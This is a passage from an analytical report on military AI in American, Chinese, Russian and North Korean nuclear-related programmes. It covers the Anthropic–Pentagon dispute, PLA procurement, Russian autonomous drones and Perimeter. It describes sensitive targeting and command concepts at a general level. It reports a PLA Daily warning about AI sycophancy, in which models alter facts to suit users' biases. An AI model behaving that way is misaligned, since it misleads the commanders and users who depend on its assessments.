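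Some of the best evidence of actual use comes from NNSA orders to stop work. When President Trump told agencies in February 2026 to drop Anthropic's products, the NNSA instructed its teams to pause any work it funded "where Anthropic's AI model or AI capability is being used", and sent stop-work orders to the company. These documents, cited in a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, indicate that the agency's use of Claude had gone beyond the safety evaluation that Saltini and colleagues described. They do not identify the projects, which could have concerned warhead design, production, the spread of nuclear weapons or office work.

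AI in laboratory research is therefore deployed, while its use in designing, producing or certifying particular warheads is inferred.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time nobody in the Pentagon treated these two exclusions as a security problem. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when officials wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

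In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive made a mainly practical argument about weapons. He said today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved, although such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

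Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to do either thing, but they objected to a supplier having any say. The chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes an official as saying that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". The objection has some merit, because the boundary of "autonomous warfare" is debatable and a commander does not want to debate it with a vendor during a battle.

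The story about a missile attack reflects that fear. Albergotti reported that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during such an attack. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes an intercontinental missile and places the meeting in January. Anthropic called the account of Amodei's answer "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract would have permitted missile defence.

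Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of their limits. The date fits Albergotti's version, and Anthropic denied the alleged answer but did not deny that the subject had come up. A hypothetical missile attack therefore very probably came up in the talks, but what Amodei said remains one side's word against the other's. In both press accounts the question was about shooting missiles down, and neither account is evidence that anyone proposed using Claude to launch nuclear weapons.

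Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The bombing of Iran began the next day, while Maven was still using Claude. Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks.

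Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was distrust of the company. The judge found that distrust hard to reconcile with an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close".

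The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during an active conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, both judges who later formed the majority stressed how unpredictable such models are. That argument alone would apply equally to the companies replacing Anthropic. It justifies excluding only Anthropic if this particular supplier cannot be trusted, and the two courts' main disagreement is over that claim. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026),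 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, but for now the exclusion stands under one of the two laws.

Neither of the disputed limits mentions nuclear operations, so keeping them would not have stopped a planner from using Claude to compare nuclear strike options. Anthropic could not have noticed such use, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The district court described the company's usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a supplier also gives up the right to object, and the law and the Pentagon's own rules determine whether a conventional model may do nuclear work.

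## Chinese programmes

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has published thousands of requests for military AI but very little about AI in its nuclear operations. Most claims about AI in Chinese nuclear forces are therefore inferences from conventional projects, research papers and weapons that have both nuclear and conventional roles.

### Intelligentisation

Intelligentisation is the PLA's term for rebuilding its way of war around AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes it as the last of three stages of modernisation. Mechanisation brought in modern machinery, informatisation brings in networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI and other emerging technologies. Chinese leaders hope that commanders with AI will decide faster and strike more precisely.

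The PLA is pursuing informatisation and intelligentisation together, which *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) lists among the benchmarks for 2027, the PLA's centenary. The milestone for wider modernisation is 2035, and the PLA treats intelligentisation as a main requirement for a world-class military. Outsiders cannot infer from either date when a particular weapon will have AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, urged the armed forces to meet their 2027 goals and to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026).

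PLA doctrine already gives AI a role in choosing targets. In what the PLA calls system destruction warfare, it would try to paralyse an opponent by striking its communication networks, sensors and command systems. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, uses AI to find the weak points in such systems. Many of the American ones also serve nuclear operations, so a list of weak points for a conventional war could easily lead to the incidental attacks that Acton warns about.

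The PLA also wants AI to compensate for the judgement of its officers, which it does not fully trust. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, consider drone warfare too fast for the Chinese chain of command. They point to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, as an example. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. Software that advises officers without giving them more authority might appeal to a party that wants both speed and control.

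### What the PLA has asked for

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset closely. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. A request is evidence that a PLA unit wanted something, but it does not show that a company delivered it or that troops use it. These projects therefore count as announced. The collection contains no classified documents, so it is a poor source on nuclear command software.

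Several requests were for decision-support systems. One was for software to predict the course of events, and another was for help planning responses to "major international and domestic events". A more tactical system would control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Requests for targeting software focused on finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA wanted programs that could combine video, optical satellite images and synthetic aperture radar, which can make images at night and through cloud. Many requests concerned ships and submarines, since the US Navy would be a main opponent in a war over Taiwan. The requests for land targeting included technology to help missiles distinguish a target from background clutter.

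The evidence for AI on satellites is better. Saalman reports that China equipped its Jilin-1 commercial satellite with AI in April 2022 and achieved 95 percent precision in identifying small objects. Precision usually means the share of detections that are correct, so a program with this score could still miss many objects. Saalman also reports that an AI-powered Chinese satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. AI on Chinese satellites therefore counts as deployed, though these reports do not establish how reliably it can follow a carrier in wartime.

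War-game software is at an earlier stage, and the following examples all count as tested. DataExa, a PLA supplier, has built an AI simulator called AlphaWar. Researchers from the PLA's now-disbanded Strategic Support Force connected an experimental military AI to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. A team at the PLA's Information Engineering University reportedly uses simulation results to advise people and improve the software.

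In 2020, PLA units and state aerospace institutes awarded contracts for communications, group-control software and collision-avoidance sensors for drone swarms. The Decoder describes uncrewed vehicles and combat aircraft as the focus of China's military parade in September 2025. The parade was evidence that the hardware existed, but it revealed little about how well the vehicles could work together in combat.

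### DeepSeek and other commercial models

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the PLA can run them on its own closed networks. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a cluster of uncrewed vehicles. A military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that combined DeepSeek and other large models with functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

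Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. But the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents over six months. The lower number is safer because Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld.

Saalman reports that the PLA uses DeepSeek for non-combat support, so this use counts as deployed. Evidence of combat use is weaker. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025) describes the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Norinco has unveiled the vehicle, but this does not establish that troops have it. The PLA also issued a tender for packs of AI-powered robot dogs, but Reuters could not confirm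 whether anyone fulfilled it (DroneXL, 2025).

Headlines can exaggerate the evidence about China's military AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees. The procurement records it describes show that the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, but do not show that the system is in service.

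Chinese military researchers also use distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model learns some of the large model's abilities but needs much less computing power. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which describe the technique. Researchers in one PLA intelligence and cyber unit could not put a foreign model on a classified network, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries.

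Shrinking a model could matter for weapons because it lets the model work without a connection to a data centre. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and support targeting decisions when their communications were cut. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated maritime operations. A model small enough for a drone might also fit in a missile, but neither project is evidence that the PLA has installed one in a missile.

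### Claims about nuclear-related systems

Saalman's survey lists in unusual detail the Chinese nuclear-related systems that might contain AI. Its summary states that China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance and situational awareness into these systems. In the body, however, Saalman introduces them as those with "the strongest potential for AI integration", and many of the individual descriptions are conditional.

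| System | Evidence in the body of Saalman's survey | Grade for AI |
|---|---|---|
| DF-26 missile | Pattern recognition "would" improve strikes on moving ships | Inferred |
| Hypersonic gliders | The chances of adding AI grow as gliders enter the force | Inferred |
| H-6N and H-20 bombers | They "may have some level of AI inclusion" | Inferred |
| Radars and early warning | A state company began work on deep-learning target recognition as early as 2015 | Inferred |
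| Jilin-1 satellite | China equipped it with AI in 2022 | Deployed on a commercial satellite |

Saalman found no discussion of AI in connection with China's submarine-launched JL-2 and JL-3 missiles. Researchers at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, have published work that uses AI to study materials and debris from high-speed collisions. The academy therefore uses AI in its research, as the American weapons laboratories do, but its use of AI to design particular warheads is an inference.

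### The DF-26

The DF-26 is a road-mobile ballistic missile with an estimated range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach the American bases on Guam. Crews can reportedly fit the same missile with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, which makes it the clearest Chinese example of a dual-capable weapon that might use AI.

The PLA Rocket Force operates the DF-26. Saalman cites a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute that describes separate command routes for conventional and nuclear campaigns. The Rocket Force contributes to conventional campaigns under a joint command. Nuclear authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. In a nuclear campaign, the commission's orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint command. A DF-26 unit with both roles might therefore receive conventional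 targets from one headquarters and nuclear orders from another.

Ships are difficult targets for a ballistic missile because they move. A carrier travelling at 30 knots would cover about 18 kilometres during a missile's 20-minute flight. The Rocket Force would first need satellites or other sensors to find and identify the ship. Software would then predict its position, and the crew would launch towards that area. As the warhead came down, a radar or other sensor on board would have to locate the ship and guide the warhead towards it.

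AI target recognition could help at the beginning and the end of this process. A model trained on satellite images could pick out a carrier among merchant ships. A smaller model on the missile could use learned patterns to distinguish the carrier from waves, escorts and decoys in the seeker's data. The PLA's requests for ship tracking and clutter removal are consistent with these uses, but Probasco and colleagues do not connect them to the DF-26. Older guidance with fixed rules might also work, so the missile's anti-ship role does not prove that it uses machine learning.

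If a missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, guidance software developed for conventional strikes could also be used for nuclear ones. Target recognition would make little difference against an air base, which doesn't move and which a nuclear warhead could destroy even if it missed by a few hundred metres. It would matter more against a carrier group at sea. Saalman also suggests that AI could help Chinese missiles choose the best response to missile defences. This would raise the chance of getting through those defences (PTP in the damage-expectancy formula), whichever warhead the missile carried.

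This argument may be weaker if the seeker is part of the conventional warhead section, because crews would then remove it when they fitted a nuclear warhead. Even then, the satellites and software that find the target and plan the missile's course would still serve both missions.

AI could also increase the nuclear risk from the DF-26 without being used in the missile's nuclear version. If AI made conventional DF-26 strikes more effective, Chinese commanders would have more reason to use them early in a war, and the United States would face more launches that might be nuclear.

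### Hypersonic gliders

A rocket accelerates a hypersonic glider and releases it to manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere towards its target. China's DF-ZF glider can carry a conventional or nuclear payload and has reportedly entered service on the DF-17 missile. In August 2021 China tested a glider on a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a weapon partway round the Earth in a low orbit before bringing it down. Saalman describes the test's purpose as ostensibly nuclear.

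AI could help a hypersonic glider avoid interceptors and adjust its controls as the air around it changes. Chinese researchers have published papers on estimating a hypersonic vehicle's aerodynamic behaviour and on gliders that fly in formation autonomously. These papers are evidence of research, but it is still an inference that the gliders themselves use AI.

One of Saalman's examples concerns defence. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of a hypersonic glider, which would help the PLA track or intercept an enemy's glider rather than guide its own.

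### Early warning

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government listed strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response among the nuclear capabilities it was building. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but a better warning network would still let its leaders launch in retaliation before incoming warheads landed. If they chose to do so, they would depend on the network much as American leaders depend on theirs.

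The China Aerospace Studies Institute report describes layered sensors, some of which China is only thought to be developing. They include early-warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars meant to detect stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Because stealth aircraft and cruise missiles can carry conventional weapons, much of this network is dual-use. Joint theatre command posts are to collect and analyse its data, and would also help to run a conventional war. An enemy in such a war would have good reason to attack these posts, and their loss could also weaken China's ability to detect a nuclear attack.

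The most relevant evidence of AI comes from the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state arms maker that began work as early as 2015 on deep learning for recognising targets and on combining data from several radars. Such software could confirm a faint object that no single radar could identify with confidence. But it could also hide disagreement between sensors by merging their data before an officer saw it, which would defeat the purpose of having independent sensors.

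Saalman expects AI to help the Rocket Force sort through data and pass on warnings faster, but does not identify a missile-warning system that already uses machine learning. The AI "early warning platform" in a 2020 contract detects cyber threats, not missiles.

### The Chinese debate

Some Chinese experts think AI could make nuclear war less likely. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other. They thought states could counter some of the new dangers by technical means, such as stronger missile silos, and that AI could help verify disarmament. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University similarly argued that more reliable detection in early-warning systems could prevent a mistaken response.

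Chen and Zhu also warned that AI could upset deterrence by making retaliation look less credible, even without destroying a country's nuclear forces. They cited Chinese and Russian fears that the United States could track mobile launchers. A threatened state might respond by deceiving enemy sensors, attacking them or rushing unsafe AI into service. Deception could protect its missiles, but it would also make misjudgement more likely. In a crisis, leaders might think they had to choose between attacking too early and losing.

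Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about who would have the better AI. Reconnaissance that reassures one government about its rival's intentions can also help it find the rival's missiles. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States, so its experts have particular reason to worry about reconnaissance being used to find missiles. Yuan reports that they also expect AI to improve American missile defences, which would threaten any Chinese missiles that survived a first strike.

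Zhang also worries that neither side can easily work out why the other's AI recommends an action, so neither can predict what the other will do in a crisis. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, has a similar concern about a country's own systems. He warns that if the AI used in nuclear control is opaque, leaders could doubt the system's decisions in an emergency.

These writings are better evidence of what Chinese experts fear than of what the PLA has built. Saalman notes that they draw heavily on Western research and often discuss American systems. Official policy is also hard to interpret. China endorsed human control over nuclear use in a 2024 statement with the United States, but its 2025 white paper referred only to "relevant weapons systems".

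*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called for action against language models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. The warning was about military AI in general, but the same flaw could undermine the use of AI to prevent nuclear misjudgement. A commander who already suspected an attack could receive an assessment that made a false alarm look convincing.

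## Russian programmes

Russia's military AI is easier to study than China's because Russia has used much of it against Ukraine, where investigators can take apart the wreckage. Most of this AI is in cheap strike drones. Russia's nuclear forces also depend heavily on computers, but the publicly known systems follow fixed rules, and some of their designs are decades older than the drones.

### Strike drones

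Ukrainian jammers cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, so Russian engineers have moved more of the work onto the drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, describes several models in combat use, with widely varying degrees of autonomy.

The Lancet costs about $50,000. Its operator chooses a target from a reconnaissance drone's video and can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach. CSIS traces the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, sells for finding forest fires and faults in energy infrastructure.

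The Molniya drone began in volunteers' garages, is made of foam and plywood, and originally cost about $300. Once the operator has locked onto a target, a simple vision program keeps the drone pointed at it even if the radio link fails. The program follows a moving, high-contrast shape and cannot tell a tank from a lorry. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

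The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer running YOLOv5, an openly available object-detection network, and can search for targets without satellite navigation. V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, and CSIS infers from this that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. CSIS also describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. But V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been involved in the May attack.

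On 6 July 2026 a small drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three people, according to Kramer (2026) in the New York Times. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had picked the station but the software chose the final target, The Insider reports. The software's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued in June 2025 that vision-equipped drones could not distinguish targets on their own, a judgement that is now out of date.

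Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim is debatable because people had chosen the place, and CSIS had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties.

Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said in December 2025 that deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year and would grow, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). Ukrainian intelligence has also found a Jetson computer in an upgraded Shahed, the long-range attack drone of Iranian design. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* says only that the part is "believed" to allow target recognition, so the drone's use of AI is inferred.

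### Command software

Russia has had less success linking its whole force. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes two decades of work on an Automated Command and Control System, the Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's joint network. The Defence Ministry produced many technical standards and adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, but front-line units still lack a complete network. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

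Russian troops widely use Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs whose developer is unknown. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, and Glaz works out its coordinates from the drone's flight data. Groza puts the target on a map and calculates range, deflection and elevation from stored firing tables. An officer sends these to the gun crew, and the drone operator marks where the first shell lands so that Groza can correct the aim. According to CSIS, this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. None of these steps needs machine learning, so Glaz/Groza is better evidence of useful automation than of AI.

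Russia may later use the battlefield data it collects to develop AI. In 2025 Belousov ordered a database of drone damage that links each operator's footage to a personal number and supplies training material for AI models. He also announced Svod, a new system to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield, with trials due that autumn.

Russian military specialists rate their own AI for images, radar and sound at six to nine on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and language processing at one to three, which is early research. CSIS found no certified military language tools in service, though it expects engineers to adapt open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama. Demand for such tools is high because paperwork takes up more than 55 percent of commanders' time when they plan and run operations. In Russian military writing, AI's role is to forecast losses and the pace of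 an advance and to suggest courses of action, while the commander decides.

### Direction and chips

The Defence Ministry set up the Rubicon centre in August 2024 as an elite drone unit and a training school, partly copying volunteer groups that had moved faster than the army. Rubicon is now the leading formation in the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch established in 2025. In February 2026, Putin created a presidential AI commission whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex.

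Putin wants defence to rely only on Russian AI, but the hardware is largely foreign. CSIS examined 705 AI-relevant components that Ukraine recovered from Russian drones. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the components, although China is the main route for Western chips reaching Russia despite sanctions. Sokolov notes in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that Russia hopes by 2030 to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011.

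### Automation in the nuclear forces

In an article summarised by the NATO Defense College, Vasily Burenok, who heads a Russian military research institute, complained of a "fashionable tendency" to describe any command system with simple programmed algorithms as AI. His complaint applies particularly to nuclear command, where Russia has long had extensive automation.

*Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes how a launch order is normally sent. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase called Cheget, a portable terminal of the automated command system Kazbek. Missile command posts need a code from at least two of the three briefcases before they can use nuclear weapons. A newer generation of the system, due to arrive in stages after 2016, was to send orders directly to missile launchers and assign targets to newer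 missiles in flight. This would save time but might leave fewer people able to notice a mistake. Ryabikhin does not mention machine learning in Kazbek.

Early warning is even more automated. When satellites or radars detect something, software determines whether to raise the threat level. The operator reports over a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error and should go no further. Designers had planned to let operators judge the satellite images themselves, but removed that channel. They argued that highly qualified experts had written and checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. Ryabikhin, a former Soviet Air Force officer, concedes that no algorithm can account for every natural event or human mistake.

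People still assess what Russia's warning system detects. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, quotes an account of a real missile launch that the system detected. Radars and command posts established that there had been a launch, but personnel made "the final decision on the validity of the launch" after analysing the missile's flight. Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes on the report, identifies the missile as a North Korean one from March 2022. Personnel had time for that analysis because the launch was an isolated foreign test, but they might not have time in a large attack.

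### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is a backup for the case in which an attack destroys the leadership and the normal command network. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence watched the Soviet Union fire two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. According to Blair (1993), who made the system public in the West, this was a Perimeter exercise. The system entered service in the mid-1980s, and the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. It therefore counts as deployed. Details of how it works come mostly from former Soviet officers and Western writers, who describe roughly this sequence:

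1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet (now Russian) territory. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists seismic shock, light and air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff. If the links work and there are no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, because someone is presumably alive to give orders.
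4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the people on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, gives this and the previous step. Beudot puts the number of duty officers at three.
5. If the officers go ahead, special command missiles take off and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles in silos and submarines.

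In this version, people decide at the start and again just before the command missiles launch. Not everyone accepts that the second decision existed. *The Dead Hand* (2009) cites declassified interviews with former Soviet officials which suggest that the system may have been fully automatic, though some of the officials doubted that it was ever fully deployed. Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "automatic", since missiles could leave their silos without crews, as Beudot describes, even if an officer in the bunker had to release the command missiles. Public evidence favours a human decision in the bunker but is not conclusive.

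Ryabikhin repeats "unconfirmed information" that Perimeter's central component is based on AI software. The reported sequence does not require AI. It is fixed-rule automation, a short series of if-then tests of the kind engineers could program in the 1980s. Russia has since modernised the system and may have added machine learning to the sensors, but that is speculation.

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired magazine passage in which two Soviet veterans of the system, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and Moscow was destroyed. American leaders get much the same reassurance from their submarines. People who worked on such a system have reasons to present it favourably, but the logic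 is sound as long as the sensors and communication links work as intended. A conventional attack that cut the General Staff's communications would meet one of the two conditions for transferring launch authority, leaving the explosion sensors as the only technical check.

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear retaliation through Perimeter because it feared losing its leaders, using computers far weaker than the one in a V2U drone. Russia's shortage of advanced chips is therefore little reassurance about automation in its nuclear forces. Its drones are also not evidence that Perimeter uses machine learning, since the two were developed in different eras to solve different problems.

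### Poseidon

Poseidon is Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks testing it among the projects that interest Putin most, ahead of the wider modernisation of Russia's nuclear forces. The drone is considered tested.

Poseidon would need some autonomy because seawater blocks most radio signals, so no operator could steer it continuously across an ocean. It would have to keep its depth, follow a course and avoid the seabed by itself, but fixed-rule software might be enough for these tasks. Machine learning would be more useful for recognising ships or defences in sonar data, but there is no public evidence that Poseidon does this. Its reported autonomy therefore does not establish that it contains modern AI.

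A human would presumably decide to use Poseidon before launch, as with a ballistic missile. But a missile arrives within about half an hour, whereas Poseidon, travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, would need 60 hours to cover 6,000 kilometres, and a war could end in that time. The ability to reach Poseidon with an order to stop may therefore matter more than the sophistication of its navigation, but Russia has not made public whether it has that ability.

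### Statements about AI in the missile forces

The Strategic Missile Forces operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles. According to the Knowt notes, Karakayev has said that their system for delivering combat orders is automated but not automatic, meaning it still needs people. He has also promoted "fourth generation automated control systems" with triple communication links, in remarks reported by DefenceTalk's *Strategic Missile Forces upgrade command and control systems*, but neither statement is a claim about AI.

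There is slightly more evidence of AI in the missile forces' security systems and drones. Sputnik's *Flawless Guard* (2016) reported Karakayev's announcement that one missile regiment had begun testing an automated security system armed with a cannon. The system was tested, but its use of AI is only inferred. Interfax's *Troops in Siberia develop protection for Yars strategic missile systems* reported that crews of Yars mobile missiles practised hiding from satellites during an exercise and tried new ways of using drones. These apparently included AI-based object detection, although the article's English is garbled. That also counts as tested. The missile forces more than doubled their drone fleet in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia’s Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025), and plan to add reconnaissance and strike models. If those models carry the same vision software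 as the drones in Ukraine, a nuclear force will be using conventional military AI for security and reconnaissance.

The Kremlin made the broadest statement in December 2025. It said the arms programme for 2027–2036 would make wide use of new technologies, including AI, and in the next sentence listed strategic nuclear forces among the "top priority areas", according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025). Sokolov reads this as an explicit plan to put AI into nuclear forces, including Poseidon. But the Kremlin did not mention Poseidon, and its list of priorities may concern the whole programme rather than AI. The use of AI in any particular nuclear function remains an inference.

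### The 2024 nuclear doctrine

Russia's 2014 military doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was under threat. The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 lowered this threshold to conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity. Russia may also consider nuclear use if it has reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in a massive attack and are crossing its border. As in the 2020 version, it may also consider nuclear use after enemy action against critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The doctrine treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

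Russia has nuclear weapons for a limited response as well as an all-out one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), US Strategic Command estimates that up to 2,000 of Russia's about 4,600 warheads are for theatre use.

These conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it. Ukraine's strikes on bomber bases and early-warning radar arguably met the condition about critical facilities without leading to nuclear use. Still, the doctrine makes conventional drones relevant to nuclear decisions, whether or not the drones contain AI. It also gives no number for a "massive" attack, so a planner preparing to send several hundred drones across the border could not tell from the text whether Moscow would treat them as grounds for nuclear use.

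## North Korean and Iranian programmes

North Korea and Iran both advertise AI in their drones and missiles. Outsiders can verify less of this than they can for Russia, because most of the public information comes from state media. Only North Korea has nuclear weapons and a nuclear command system into which AI could be introduced, so only its claims about AI could apply to its own nuclear operations.

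### The October 2026 drone exhibition

On 29 October 2026, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un attended the opening of a drone exhibition at the Wonsan-Kalma seaside resort. The exhibition, called "Unmanned Aviation Technology Development-2026", included both new and old aircraft (Reddy, *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones*, 2026). South Korea's Unification Ministry said it was the North's first exhibition only for drones (ABC News, *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology*, 2026).

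The exhibits ranged from large "strategic" drones to small suicide attack drones. Analysts identified a tailless, flying-wing stealth drone and racks of loitering munitions similar to the American Switchblade 600 in the official photographs, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). The mock targets in the firing display that followed resembled South Korean K9 howitzers, American Abrams tanks and radar vehicles.

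Kim told the audience that using high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority. He had ordered mass production of suicide drones in November 2024, watched tests of AI-equipped versions in March 2025, and called AI a top priority for weapons modernisation that September. The drones therefore count as tested, but their AI counts only as announced because North Korea has not shown what the software does. North Korea also did not let independent journalists attend the October event, and a photograph of a drone hitting a vehicle does not show whether software or a person steered it.

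Even so, these drones could plausibly use some AI. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to help Russia since October 2024, and that they gained experience in drone and electronic warfare. They could have learned about vision programs like the one in Russia's Molniya drone. Such programs need little computing power, so limits on North Korea's access to advanced chips would not rule them out.

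### The 600 mm rocket launcher

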